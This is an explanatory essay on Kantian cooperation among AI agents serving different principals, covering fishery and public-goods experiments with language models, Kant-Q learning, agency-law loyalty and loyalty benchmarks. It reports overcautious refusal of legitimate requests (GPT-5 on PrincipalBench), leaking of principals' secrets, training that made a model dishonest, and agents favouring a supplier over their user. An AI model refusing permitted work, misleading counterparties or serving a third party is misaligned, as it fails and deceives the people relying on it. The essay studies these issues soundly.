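Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory explaining that if everyone took more than a specified sustainable amount, there would be less of the resource next month. This extended average survival by 4 months and raised each agent's total take by 29 units, about 24 per cent of a possible 120. These averages leave out two cases in which the resource had already lasted the full year.

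The effect was large, but the sentence both asked the agents to consider what would happen if everyone overfished and told them the sustainable amount. When the researchers asked the models to choose a catch on their own, the models chose a sustainable one at most 30 per cent of the time. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from having the arithmetic done for them. Even a selfish agent has some reason to avoid overfishing a lake it will fish again next month, so the agents could have benefited from the reminder without reasoning in Roemer's way.

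Without the sentence, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent when a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months.

### What longer reasoning did to contributions

Experiments in 2025 mostly found that models became less cooperative when they reasoned for longer, rather than working out the Kantian answer for themselves. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a public-goods game in which four players each decide whether to put their money into a common pot. The pot doubles and the players share it equally. A contributor gets back only half of their contribution, so each player always earns more by keeping the money. But if all four contribute, each doubles their money, so a Kantian player contributes.

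GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. The researchers also compared models from four developers with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows how many times each contributed in 100 trials.

| Developer and models | Without built-in reasoning | With built-in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
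| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard and extended thinking | 99 | 93 |

Claude is an important exception because it reasoned at length and still contributed. The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. GPT-4o wrote its own reasoning steps, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. Steps like this lead towards a best reply, and a chain that ended with the Kantian question might have led away from one.

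The reasoning models also did badly as a group. Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but the groups earned less as the number of o1 players rose.

A second experiment had less uniform results. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds, each with 20 tokens per round to contribute or keep. The agents could also join an institution whose members rewarded and punished one another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens and GPT-4o 13.7, compared with 9.2 for the reasoning model o1-preview and 5.4 for o1-mini, also a reasoning model. But the average contribution of OpenAI's o3-mini rose with its reasoning setting, from 9.3 at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6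 at high. All the models in the two experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and more capable ones have since replaced them, so these results are a poor guide to how current agents behave.

### Learning only from the steps on which everyone acted alike

Another approach builds the Kantian question into how agents learn, rather than relying on them to think of it. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) does this by modifying Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns by trial and error. An ordinary Q-learning agent keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. After every action, it adjusts that action's estimate based on the reward it received and the situation it is now in. It treats the other agents as part of its surroundings, so in a prisoner's dilemma it learns to defect.

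A Kant-Q agent's table instead estimates the value of everyone taking a given action. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Take the action with the highest estimate, or occasionally explore by taking a random one.
2. Observe your own reward, the new situation, and a signal that shows whether all the agents took the same action.
3. If they did, replace the old estimate with (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the new situation).
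4. If they didn't, leave the table unchanged.

Here γ is the weight on future rewards, which was 0.9 in the experiments. The parameter α determines how far each new observation moves the estimate, and it shrinks as observations accumulate.

The agent ignores every step on which the actions differed, so it never learns what it would gain by exploiting the others. It learns as if it were the only decision-maker and its choice determined everyone's action. The other agents affect only how often it learns. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that, in symmetric games, all the agents' tables converge to the same values if matching steps keep occurring for every action in every situation. The best action in the table is then a simple Kantian equilibrium. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two Kant-Q agents learned to always cooperate, while two ordinary Q-learners learned to always defect.

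Matching steps become very rare as the number of agents and actions grows. The researchers rebuilt the GovSim fishery with eight possible catches and had the agents explore half the time. An agent that doesn't currently favour a particular catch picks it with probability 1/16, so five such agents all pick it about once in a million steps. Training lasted a million steps, so the agents learned almost nothing about catches that none of them favoured.

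To solve this, the agents agreed before training on a random seed, a starting number for their random-number generators. Every agent then drew the same random catch at every step, so every step was a match. After training, the agents stopped exploring and took the action with the highest estimate. The table shows how many of the twelve months they were able to fish and how many tons each agent caught.

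| Learning method | 5 agents | 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared seed | 12 months, 120 tons | 12 months, 120 tons |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4 months, 50 tons | 1 month, 20 tons |
| Ordinary Q-learning, independent exploration | 1 month, 20 tons | 1 month, 20 tons |
| Q-learning on the group's average reward, with less exploration | 12 months, 113 tons | 1 month, 20 tons |

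The five agents that learned from the group's average reward came close to the Kantian result, but they divided the fish unequally. They learned how much the group should take but not how much each agent should take, because their reward was the same however they divided the catch. Istrate finds this freedom in how to divide the total in team reasoning but not in Kantian optimization.

In the fishery, the agents share a seed, so they all act alike at every training step. The Kant-Q rule never has a step to ignore, and an ordinary Q-learner with the same seed would make exactly the same updates. The comparison with ordinary Q-learning therefore shows the benefit of making agents explore together, rather than the effect of the Kant-Q rule. The prisoner's dilemma is a better test of the rule because the agents explored independently there.

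The assumption that everyone will act alike can be literally true for copies of one AI system, so it needn't be magical thinking. Bharadwaj and colleagues recommend Kant-Q mainly for such cases. The method requires all the agents to have the same available actions and the same view of the situation, and to agree on the value of each common action. It also requires somebody to compare the agents' actions and tell them truthfully whether they matched.

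Kant-Q has no defence against defectors. If one of five agents that have finished training is replaced by an agent that takes 50 tons, the other four will go on catching 10 tons each from a full lake. A Kant-Q agent also can't learn the value of cooperating from an opponent that always defects, because the two never cooperate on the same step. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest testing whether the other agents are Kantian and playing a best reply if they aren't. Agents from different developers would then have to find out who else is ready to cooperate, as Regan's cooperators had to.

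## Two agents paying for a common service: universalizing while staying loyal

Trained Kant-Q agents keep cooperating with a defector. If each agent acts for a different principal, this hurts the cooperator's principal, so it matters whether an agent can choose in Roemer's way while owing its principal undivided loyalty.

Suppose Ada's and Ben's agents each decide how much to contribute to a service that both principals use. If Ada's agent contributes a and Ben's contributes b, the service is worth a + b to each principal, and Ada pays a²/2. Her net benefit is therefore

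a + b − a²/2,

and Ben's is a + b − b²/2. One more unit from Ada's agent always brings her 1 but costs her about a, so her agent does best by contributing 1, whatever Ben's agent does. The same is true for Ben. In the non-cooperative outcome both agents contribute 1 and each principal gets 2 − 0.5, or 1.5.

If both agents contribute the same amount c, each principal gets 2c − c²/2. This is greatest at c = 2, so both should contribute 2, which gives each principal 2. No other pair of contributions gives a higher combined payoff. But if Ben's agent contributes 2 and Ada's contributes only 1, Ada gets 2.5, so a loyal agent has the same temptation as in the running dilemma.

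### What a free-rider costs Ada

Now suppose Ben's agent contributes 1 whatever Ada's agent does, and Ada's agent knows it. If her agent chooses the contribution it would most like both of them to make, it still contributes 2. Ada then gets 1 and Ben gets 2.5.

The multiplicative test takes some account of what Ben's agent does. If both agents multiplied their contributions by r, Ada would get

r(a + b) − r²a²/2.

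Her agent passes the test if it would not change r from 1. The derivative at r = 1 is a + b − a², so this requires a² = a + b. If b = 1, the positive solution is a = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The service is then worth 2.618 to each principal. Ada pays 1.309 and keeps 1.309, while Ben pays 0.5 and keeps 2.118.

Ada would have had 1.5 if her agent had contributed 1. The agent contributes more because it imagines both agents raising their contributions together, which it knows won't happen. Starting from 1 each, Ada would gain 0.095 if both agents contributed 10 per cent more, but she loses 0.005 if only her own agent does.

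### Counting from the non-cooperative level

So far the agents have applied the test to their whole contributions, with zero as the reference point. Suppose they instead apply it only to what they contribute above 1, the amount each would have contributed anyway.

Let s be the amount above 1 that Ada's agent contributes, and t the amount above 1 that Ben's contributes. Putting a = 1 + s and b = 1 + t into Ada's net benefit gives

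1.5 + t − s²/2.

Her payoff falls with her own agent's extra contribution, s, and rises with Ben's agent's, t. If both extras were multiplied by r, she would get 1.5 + rt − r²s²/2. The derivative at r = 1 is t − s², so her agent passes the test when s² = t.

If the other agent is a free-rider, t is 0, so s is 0 too. Both agents contribute 1, both principals get 1.5, and Ben gains nothing at Ada's expense. If both agents are Kantian, s equals t, and s = 1 solves s² = s. Both agents then contribute 2 and each principal gets 2, as before. The table also shows a reference point halfway between these two cases.

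| Level that counts as zero | Kantian's contribution against a free-rider | Ada gets | Ben gets | Each gets if both agents are Kantian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.618 | 1.309 | 2.118 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.375 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Moving the reference point to 1 also protects Ada against partners that contribute only a little extra. Since s² = t, she gets 1.5 + t/2, which is at least 1.5 if Ben's agent contributes at least 1. Ben's agent can still profit from knowing how hers responds. If it contributes about 1.63, her agent contributes 1.79, and Ben gets 2.10 while Ada gets 1.81. Ada does worse than under the efficient plan but better than if nobody had cooperated.

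The protection has a drawback, because s² = s has a second solution, s = 0, at which two Kantian agents both contribute 1 and still pass the test, like fishers who all stay at home. They need a convention for selecting the better equilibrium, much as two agents who accept Parfit's R3 need to expect giving rather than keeping. An opening offer only slightly above 1 could be enough if the agents exchange provisional offers and each answers the other's latest offer with the contribution that passes the test. An offer of 1.01 then leads to replies of 1.1, 1.32, 1.56 and 1.75, with later offers approaching 2, whereas the offers stay at 1 if the first is exactly 1.

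Unlike a simple Kantian, the agents also need to know what each would contribute without cooperation.

### Who chooses the scale?

The payoffs and the available contributions were the same in every row of the table, and a Nash equilibrium would not have changed. According to *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (2026), this difference was the basis of Sher's (2020) objection in *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium* that relabelling the actions can change the Kantian prediction even when everyone's payoffs stay the same. Sher concludes that, in addition to people's preferences, the theory needs a privileged way of measuring what they do.

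In a review of Roemer's book *How We Cooperate*, Gold makes a similar point with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A phone call cuts out, and exactly one of the two people should ring back. If the options are "call back" and "don't call back", they must act differently. If the options are "call back if you made the original call" and "call back if you didn't", they can both do the same thing and succeed. Lewis distrusted definitions of coordination that depend on such descriptions. Gold thinks Roemer can't avoid them, since Kantian players try to act the same way and have to know what counts as the same.

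*Moral Geometry* (2026), which credits Sloev and Lianos with studying the problem of scale in symmetric games, considers what happens if a Kantian player can choose the scale. The test then becomes a strategic instrument. When the other player's best reply to a larger contribution is a smaller one, a Kantian can get as close as it likes to the other player's Nash payoff, though not above it. When the best reply to a larger contribution is also larger, the Kantian can do as well as a player who commits first and lets the other respond, which is better than the Nash payoff. (In the example here, the best reply is always 1.)

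A loyal agent would welcome this freedom. But if it picks the scale that most benefits Ada, it is choosing a scale just as it would otherwise choose a best reply, and Ben's agent has little reason to trust that both agents are universalizing in the same way. They would have more reason to trust each other if they both accepted a reference point in advance. The non-cooperative level is a natural candidate because it is what each principal can expect if cooperation fails.

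### Loyalty to what?

"Loyal" can mean three different things here, and they come apart as soon as an agent universalizes.

An agent is loyal to its principal's ends if it ranks outcomes by how well its principal does. An agent that uses Kantian optimization can be loyal in this sense, because Ada's agent considers only her net benefit when it concludes that it would like both agents to contribute 2.

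An agent may also be loyal in the sense of doing whatever is best for its principal here and now, which always means contributing 1. Against a free-rider, a Kantian that counts from zero leaves Ada 0.19 worse off than contributing 1 would. The new reference point removes this loss, but either version still leaves her 0.5 worse off against an agent that contributes 2.

The remaining sense is loyalty to the policy that the principal would have chosen in advance. Roemer's treatment of the dictator game shows why this is harder than it looks. A coin toss picks one of two players to divide a dollar. Roemer argues that risk-averse Kantians would split it equally, since before the toss each would like both players to have that policy. If Ada's agent wins the toss, sharing costs her half a dollar. Before the toss she would have preferred both agents to share, because a certain half-dollar is better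 for her than an even chance of a dollar or nothing. But if she could choose only her own agent's policy, then even before the toss she would do better with an agent that kept everything, as long as her choice didn't affect how Ben's agent behaved.

The contribution game shows how large that effect has to be. Suppose some agents free-ride and the rest are Kantians that count from 1. Kantians always recognize one another and then contribute 2. They recognize a free-rider with probability d and otherwise mistake it for a Kantian. Ada's benefit depends on her own agent and Ben's as follows.

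| | Ben's agent is Kantian | Ben's agent free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada's agent is Kantian** | 2 | 1.5 if it recognizes the free-rider, 1 if not |
| **Ada's agent free-rides** | 1.5 if Ben's agent recognizes it, 2.5 if not | 1.5 |

If d is one half or less, Ada should not choose a Kantian agent. If d is 0.75, she should choose one when more than a third of the other agents are Kantian. If d is 0.9, about one in nine is enough. If recognition is perfect, a Kantian agent is never worse for her and is better whenever it meets another Kantian.

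So an agent that uses Kantian optimization can serve Ada's ends, but it can't always choose the act that is best for her. Whether she would choose this policy depends on facts about the other agents that she may not know. Even if she would, her agent will still face a choice where contributing 1 would bring her more than following the policy.

### Is it rational or moral?

Roemer's writings suggest different reasons for optimizing this way. In his earlier account, playing the strategy one would like everyone to play is "motivated entirely by self-interest". Gold, however, reads his book as a theory about moral principles, in which people want to do the right thing provided they expect others to do it too.

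In 2020 the *Erasmus Journal for Philosophy and Economics* published comments on the book. In *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, Roemer (2020) admits that he had been ambiguous about whether Kantian optimization is a rational approach in some situations or a moral one.

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees observe that Roemer's theory prescribes actions, whereas Kant's imperative prescribes maxims for choosing actions. Roemer presumes that they are right. The distinction matters for loyal agents because an agent that universalizes the action "contribute 2" has no protection against a free-rider. Both agents could instead follow the maxim "contribute 2 if the other agent will, and otherwise 1" without either exposing its principal to exploitation. But universalizing this maxim doesn't settle whether they will both contribute 2 or both contribute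 1.

Sher's objection also makes it hard to see Kantian optimization as just a way of pursuing given preferences. Ada's preferences don't determine whether her agent should count from 0 or from 1. Some further standard has to, and if that standard is fairness or respect for what each party already has, the theory is partly moral. Roemer accepts that the labelling changes the result but interprets this differently from Sher. Istrate mentions another reading, on which Kantian equilibria are a form of rule utilitarianism.

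Kantian optimizers don't always do better than Nash players over time. *Do Kantians drive others to extinction* (Laslier 2020) uses an explicit model of evolution to show this for pure coordination games, where Roemer had claimed that Kantians drive Nash players to extinction. In the Hi-Lo game, for example, suppose Kantians always choose high, Nash players have settled on low, and nobody can tell the two kinds apart. The Kantians then do better only if they already make up more than a third of the population, the same threshold above which high is the better choice.

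For a hired agent, the purely rational reading seems too weak, because it gives Ada's agent no reason to contribute 2 once Ben's agent is certain to do so. The moral reading gives a reason, but that reason limits loyalty, as a lawyer's duty not to lie limits what she may do for a client. Ada might accept such a limit, and might even benefit from it if Ben's agent can see it. Even then, her agent would contribute 2 because of the limit, not because loyalty requires it.

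### Universalizing by degrees

An agent need not choose between ignoring the Kantian question and always obeying it. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull developed a model in which people give it some weight, κ, between 0 and 1. A player who takes action x while the other takes y acts as if its payoff were

(1 − κ) × V(x, y) + κ × V(x, x).

The first part is what the player actually gets, and the second is what the player would get if the other acted the same way. A player with κ = 0 is an ordinary self-interested player, and one with κ = 1 is a simple Kantian.

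For Ada's agent, a small increase in its contribution is worth 1 − a if only it changes and 2 − a if both change. Weighting these gives 1 + κ − a, so the agent contributes 1 + κ. This lowers Ada's payoff by κ²/2 and raises Ben's by κ. At κ = 0.1, Ada loses 0.005 and Ben gains 0.1, so if both agents are like this, each principal gains 0.095. Ada loses little because small changes around her best contribution barely affect her payoff.

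An agent that cared about Ben, and gave his net benefit the weight κ alongside Ada's, would contribute 1 + κ in this game, the same as the partial universalizer. Ada would say that agent had divided loyalties, so the matching contribution weakens the defence that a Kantian stays loyal because it considers only her interests. She may reasonably care more about what her agent does with her money than about how it decided.

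Altruists and partial universalizers behave differently in some other games. In Hi-Lo, an altruist who expects the other player to choose low also chooses low, but a partial universalizer with κ above one half still chooses high. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016) models partial universalizing differently, with a continuum of players, and also finds a game in which it is more effective than altruism.

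Alger and Weibull mainly asked which preferences evolution would favour when people can't observe one another's preferences. That depends on how often people meet others of their own kind. Suppose Ada's agent has a chance σ of meeting an agent with the same κ, and otherwise meets one from the general population. Compared with κ = 0, she gains σκ on average from better partners and loses κ²/2, so the best weight for her is κ = σ. If σ is a quarter, her agent should contribute 1.25, which gains her about 0.03. If it always meets its own kind, it should be fully Kantian.

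This calculation gives Ada a reason to choose such an agent only if her choice affects which agents hers will meet, for example because a platform pairs agents of the same type. If Ben just happens to have bought the same product, Ada's switching to a different one won't affect which agent he uses.

### Instructions that neither principal can regret

The principals could also agree on what to tell their agents to want. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Each player sends a representative skilled at playing games and by default tells it to do as well as it can. The players then look for different instructions that are certain to leave all of them at least as well off as the default, without assuming any probabilities about how the representatives will play.

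Suppose Ada's and Ben's agents want the same delivery slot, and each can insist or concede. If one insists and the other concedes, the insisting agent's principal gets 2 and the other principal gets 0. If both concede, each principal gets 1. If both insist, there is a long dispute and each principal loses 3. Now suppose the principals discover a quicker dispute procedure that would reduce each principal's loss to 1.

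Simply telling the agents about it could make things worse. If they play the equilibrium in which both choose at random, each insists a quarter of the time when a dispute costs 3, but half the time when it costs 1. More frequent disputes reduce each principal's expected benefit from 0.75 to 0.5.

Under a safe improvement, the agents would use the quick procedure but decide as though it still cost 3. They would then insist exactly as often as before, but disputes would cost less, so each principal's expected benefit would rise to 0.875. Even if the agents would have played differently, the principals can't end up worse off, provided the agents treat two games with the same stated payoffs alike.

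Each agent here follows a ranking of outcomes that isn't its principal's own. Ada's agent is literally disloyal to her ends, and it may pass up the best act for her, since she would sometimes gain if her agent alone knew the true cost of a dispute. But she has good reason to choose the policy it is loyal to, and she doesn't need to estimate how many agents are Kantian. Each principal must, however, be able to confirm that the other has given the agreed instructions. In the contribution game, they could similarly instruct both agents to contribute 2, but each principal would again like to give a different instruction in private.

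### What agency law requires

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains the legal meaning of loyalty using the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law. An agent agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and everything the agent does within that relationship must be for the principal's benefit. In the paper's example, an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 finds them for $9,000, and may not charge the principal $10,000 and keep the difference.

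This duty covers gaps in instructions, and so does implied authority, which lets an agent do what it reasonably understands the task to require. If someone asks an agent to send a document overnight and spend no more than $100, the agent may choose a $95 courier over a $75 one it considers less reliable. If it spends $150, it may have to pay the extra $50 itself.

The widget case is a conflict between principal and agent. A Kantian agent that contributes more than 1 keeps nothing for itself, so it doesn't break the rule against profiting from one's position. The requirement to act for the principal's benefit is a more serious obstacle. Contributing 1.618 to a service when the other party is known to be free-riding looks like giving away Ada's money. Contributing 2 under a plan that raises her benefit from 1.5 to 2 is much easier to defend, though she would still need to have authorized such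 plans.

Riedl and Desai worry more about a third party, the company that supplies the agent. A shopping agent might choose an item at $450 over the same item at $425 because its supplier has a deal with the seller, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer. Similarly, a company that sold agents to both Ada and Ben might want the agents to maximize the two customers' combined benefit, even when that left Ada worse off. The principals would then need to know who had decided that their agents should universalize.

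They also caution that software isn't a human agent. Legal penalties give people a reason to remain loyal, but a language model can't pay a fine and never consented to the relationship.

### How researchers test loyalty

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) measures loyalty in language models directly. Its benchmark, PrincipalBench, has 75 tasks in which a model acts for a principal while talking to a counterparty whose interests may conflict. In one, the model is selling a used car for someone who is asking $15,000, would accept $12,000 and doesn't want the buyer to know that. A model can fail by revealing the minimum, giving way under pressure, or hinting that the seller is in a hurry. It can also fail by putting a secret into a document it drafts or mishandling other people's confidences. Refusing the principal's reasonable requests also counts as a failure, so a model can't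 score well by refusing everything.

Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 core tasks, each with three different system prompts. Nine models failed on fewer than 20 per cent of runs. Three failed on more than half, including GPT-5 at 71 per cent, almost always because they refused too much. They failed to carry out legitimate requests in 67 per cent of runs but leaked information in only 3 per cent.

A prompt that told the models to treat the counterparty as an adversarial stranger helped some of the nine models but made the over-refusing ones worse. Training smaller models to copy a loyal one also tended to reduce one kind of failure while increasing the other. Li and Shi conclude that leaking less means refusing more, and that this is a structural limit. Their evidence is mostly that five attempts to get past it failed, largely with models of 8 billion parameters, so a better method might still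 succeed. Other language models played the counterparties and judged the results, and the first author works for Pine AI, which sells agents of this kind. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define loyalty as control over information. A loyal agent must not let an opponent learn exploitable facts, and must not let the opponent's claims distort its decisions. Their benchmark has 10,298 examples on topics such as bargaining, complaints and financial advice. GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints in a rental negotiation and changed its financial recommendations in response to invented endorsements.

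Huang and colleagues then trained small models against a fixed language model that tried to reconstruct the principal's secrets from each reply. Leakage fell by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges, and task success rose by up to 11 points. One of their models, with 4 billion parameters, also beat an earlier 8-billion-parameter model on PrincipalBench. This suggests that at least some small models could improve on Li and Shi's results.

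### When the secret is what the plan needs

In these benchmarks, the agent can usually do its job without revealing anything an opponent could exploit. Huang and colleagues divided each principal's information into facts that are safe to disclose and necessary for the task, and facts that an opponent could exploit. They designed the examples so that the agent never has to disclose the exploitable facts to succeed.

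Joint plans often don't allow such a clean division. Suppose the seller of the car would accept as little as $12,000 and the buyer would pay up to $13,000. Both would gain from a sale at $12,500. Their agents need to learn that the two limits overlap, but an agent that reveals its limit first invites an offer at that limit. If both keep silent, the seller may hold out for $15,000 and the buyer for $11,000 until one of them leaves. Similarly, in the contribution game with unknown costs, an agent would have to disclose something about its principal's costs before anyone could work out the non-cooperative level or the efficient plan.

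Huang and colleagues warn that fixed rules can suppress information that a task needs. Their training reward is the task score minus half the leakage score, with both scores running from 0 to 1. An agent that reveals everything and fully succeeds therefore scores 0.5. An agent that reveals nothing scores 0.33 if it makes only slight progress and 0.67 if it makes good progress. The weight of one half is a choice about how much cooperation a secret is worth, and a different principal might reasonably want another weight.

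Guarding an agent against exploitation may also make it less honest. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's report that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. If other agents can't believe what a well-guarded agent tells them about its principal's costs or its own intentions, they have less reason to contribute more than 1.

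The agents may not have to tell each other so much. Huang and colleagues are partly inspired by secure multi-party computation, cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs. Two agents could use it to find out whether a buyer's limit exceeds a seller's without learning anything else. This keeps the limits secret but doesn't make anyone report them truthfully. If the procedure also set the price halfway between the limits, the seller's agent could raise the price from $12,500 to $12,900 by reporting a limit of $12,800 instead of $12,000. The agent would also risk losing the sale, because the buyer's limit might be below $12,800.

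## Principals with unequal stakes: who gains from the joint plan

When Ada and Ben gained equally from their common service, the Kantian tests all led two cooperating agents to contribute 2 each, which also gave the largest total benefit. Suppose now that each unit contributed is still worth 1 to Ada but is worth 9 to Ben, perhaps because his business depends on the service and she uses it only occasionally. An agent that contributes x still costs its principal x²/2. If Ada's agent contributes a and Ben's contributes b, Ada's net benefit is

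a + b − a²/2,

and Ben's is

9(a + b) − b²/2.

Without cooperation, Ada's agent contributes 1 and Ben's contributes 9, because each stops where the cost of one more unit equals its value to the agent's own principal. Ada gets 9.5 and Ben gets 49.5.

If both agents contributed the same amount, Ada would want that amount to be 2 and Ben would want it to be 18, so there is no simple Kantian equilibrium and the agents need another rule. The table shows what each agent should contribute under several rules.

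| Rule | Ada's agent contributes | Ben's agent contributes | Ada gets | Ben gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | 1 | 9 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 59 |
| Multiplicative Kantian, counting from zero | 4 | 12 | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Additive Kantian | 2 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Largest total benefit | 10 | 10 | −30 | 130 | 100 |
| Multiplicative Kantian, counting from the non-cooperative level | 3.08 | 13.33 | 11.7 | 58.9 | 70.5 |

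In the multiplicative test, Ada's agent is satisfied when a² = a + b and Ben's when b² = 9(a + b). Ben's agent therefore contributes three times as much as Ada's, so Ada's contributes 4 units and Ben's 12. In the additive test, each agent imagines both contributing one more unit. That would be worth 2 to Ada and 18 to Ben, so Ada's agent stops at 2 units and Ben's at 18. The total is largest when both agents contribute until one more unit costs 10, its combined value to Ada and Ben.

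With these costs, the multiplicative test always gives the principals net benefits (here 8 and 72) in proportion to their stakes. The additive test always gives them equal net benefits, and maximizing their total net benefit always requires equal contributions.

### Efficient plans that make someone worse off

Let s be the amount Ada's agent contributes above 1, and t the amount Ben's agent contributes above 9. Ada then gets 9.5 + t − s²/2, and Ben gets 49.5 + 9s − t²/2.

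Suppose both agents contribute slightly more, with Ben's agent adding k units for each unit Ada's agent adds. Ada gains if k > s, and Ben gains if kt < 9. Some k satisfies both conditions whenever st < 9. If st > 9, both principals can gain from a suitable cut instead. A plan in which both agents contribute more than they would without cooperation is therefore efficient exactly when st = 9. All the cooperative plans in the table meet this condition, and the products for the first three are 3 × 3, 1 × 9 and 9 × 1.

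Yet each of these three plans leaves one principal worse off than no cooperation. Ada loses 1.5 under the multiplicative rule and 39.5 under the plan with the largest total, and Ben loses 31.5 under the additive rule. The additive plan has a lower total than even the non-cooperative outcome, which is itself inefficient. Parfit's revision would not require any of these plans, since it applies only where both principals would do better.

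Someone can lose even when the stakes are less unequal than this. If Ada's stake is 1, she loses under the largest-total rule when Ben's stake is above about 1.41. Ben loses under the additive rule when his stake is above 2, and Ada loses under the multiplicative rule when Ben's stake is above 4.

### A reference point that protects both principals

In *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, Sloev and Lianos (2026) measure actions from the non-cooperative level to protect Kantians from free-riders in a game between identical players. When the stakes are unequal, using this baseline also protects cooperators from each other.

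With the extra contributions s and t, Ada's agent is satisfied when s² = t, as before, and Ben's agent is satisfied when t² = 9s. Together these give s³ = 9, so s is about 2.08 and t about 4.33. Ada gains 2.16 compared with no cooperation, and Ben gains 9.36.

Both principals gain because the agents must compare the plan with every multiple of the extras, including zero, which returns both agents to the non-cooperative outcome. A plan that either principal liked less than that outcome would therefore fail that comparison. This argument works for any number of agents and any stakes.

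When the agents count contributions from zero, multiplying them by zero means that nobody contributes anything. The test therefore guarantees Ada only that she will get at least 0, and she gets 8 under the multiplicative rule. The additive test doesn't compare its plan with the non-cooperative outcome either. If both agents contribute 1 less than in the additive plan, Ada's agent contributes 1 but Ben's still contributes 17.

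An efficient plan benefits both principals only if Ada's agent contributes between 2.65 and 3.62 and Ben's contributes the matching efficient amount. This range is narrow, and the other rules don't direct the agents towards it. The non-cooperative outcome also passes the new test, as it did when the stakes were equal, so the agents still need a convention for choosing the better equilibrium.

### Any efficient plan can be Kantian

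The non-cooperative level is only one possible reference point. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, prove that for any efficient plan in which everyone contributes something, there is a reference point, possibly with a different level for each agent, that makes the plan a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. Their theorem covers games in which payoffs are concave and an increase in one agent's action either helps all the others or harms them all.

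In the example, suppose both agents imagine that Ben's agent will add k units for every unit Ada's agent adds. An extra unit from Ada's agent then seems to bring her 1 + k, so her agent contributes 1 + k. An extra unit from Ben's agent seems to bring him 9(1 + 1/k), so his agent contributes 9 + 9/k. The extras are k and 9/k, whose product is always 9, so each k gives a different efficient plan.

The rules in the table differ only in k, which is 1 for the additive rule, 3 for the multiplicative rule counted from zero, and about 2.08 for the rule counted from the non-cooperative level. Setting k to 9 gives the plan with the largest total.

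To find a reference point for a given plan, start at the plan and reduce Ben's agent's contribution by k for every unit by which you reduce Ada's. Any point on the way will do, as long as neither contribution falls below zero. In Sloev and Lianos's proof, this path is the line that touches both players' indifference curves at the plan. (An indifference curve joins plans that a player likes equally.)

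The plan in which both agents contribute 10 leaves Ada with −30. Here k is 9, so reducing the contributions by 1 and 9 gives a reference point of 9 for Ada's agent and 1 for Ben's. Both agents pass the test from this reference point. Ada's agent has no objection because Ada would get −30.5 there, which is worse than −30.

The Kantian rule still prevents waste and ensures that nobody would rather be at the reference point. But who gains, and by how much, depends entirely on which reference point the agents use. So an agent that wanted Ada to contribute 2 and one that wanted her to contribute 10 could both claim to be following the rule.

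Sloev and Lianos see this as an advantage because it separates efficiency from fairness. A society could decide which efficient outcome it considers fair and then set minimum contributions that lead Kantian players to it. They compare their result to the second welfare theorem in economics, according to which competitive markets can, under certain conditions, reach any efficient outcome if the government first redistributes what people own. In both cases, somebody must choose the outcome by other means.

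This helps a planner more than it helps two agents with different principals. Sloev and Lianos leave open how players would agree on a reference point, although they suggest that people often find it easier to agree on minimum standards than on final shares. They also suggest that equally Kantian firms in different countries may invest different amounts in protecting the environment because they start from different baselines. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any efficient pattern of contributions could count as Kantian unless researchers can identify the baseline independently.

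Both principals can also gain from baselines other than the non-cooperative level. If Ada's agent counted from 0 and Ben's from 7.5, they would contribute 3 and 13.5. Ada would get 12 and Ben about 57.4, so Ada would prefer this baseline and Ben would prefer the non-cooperative level.

### What counts as doing the same thing?

All these rules require Ada's agent to imagine Ben's agent taking an action equivalent to its own. Salonia (2025), in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, treats the choice of equivalent as a separate part of the theory, called the universalization function. Given a reference plan, the function takes an action one player is considering and returns the action that player should imagine the other taking.

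In the simple Kantian test, the function returns the same action. In the multiplicative test, if Ada's agent considers contributing 10 per cent more than in the reference plan, the function returns a 10 per cent increase from Ben's agent too. Salonia's players may also universalize only partially, like Alger and Weibull's. They aren't engaging in magical thinking, because they don't believe that their own choice affects what the other player does.

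Salonia rejects Roemer's view that Kantians differ only in how they optimize. Salonia argues that no observation could distinguish an unusual way of optimizing from unusual preferences, and that it is simpler to say Kantians have preferences about actions themselves.

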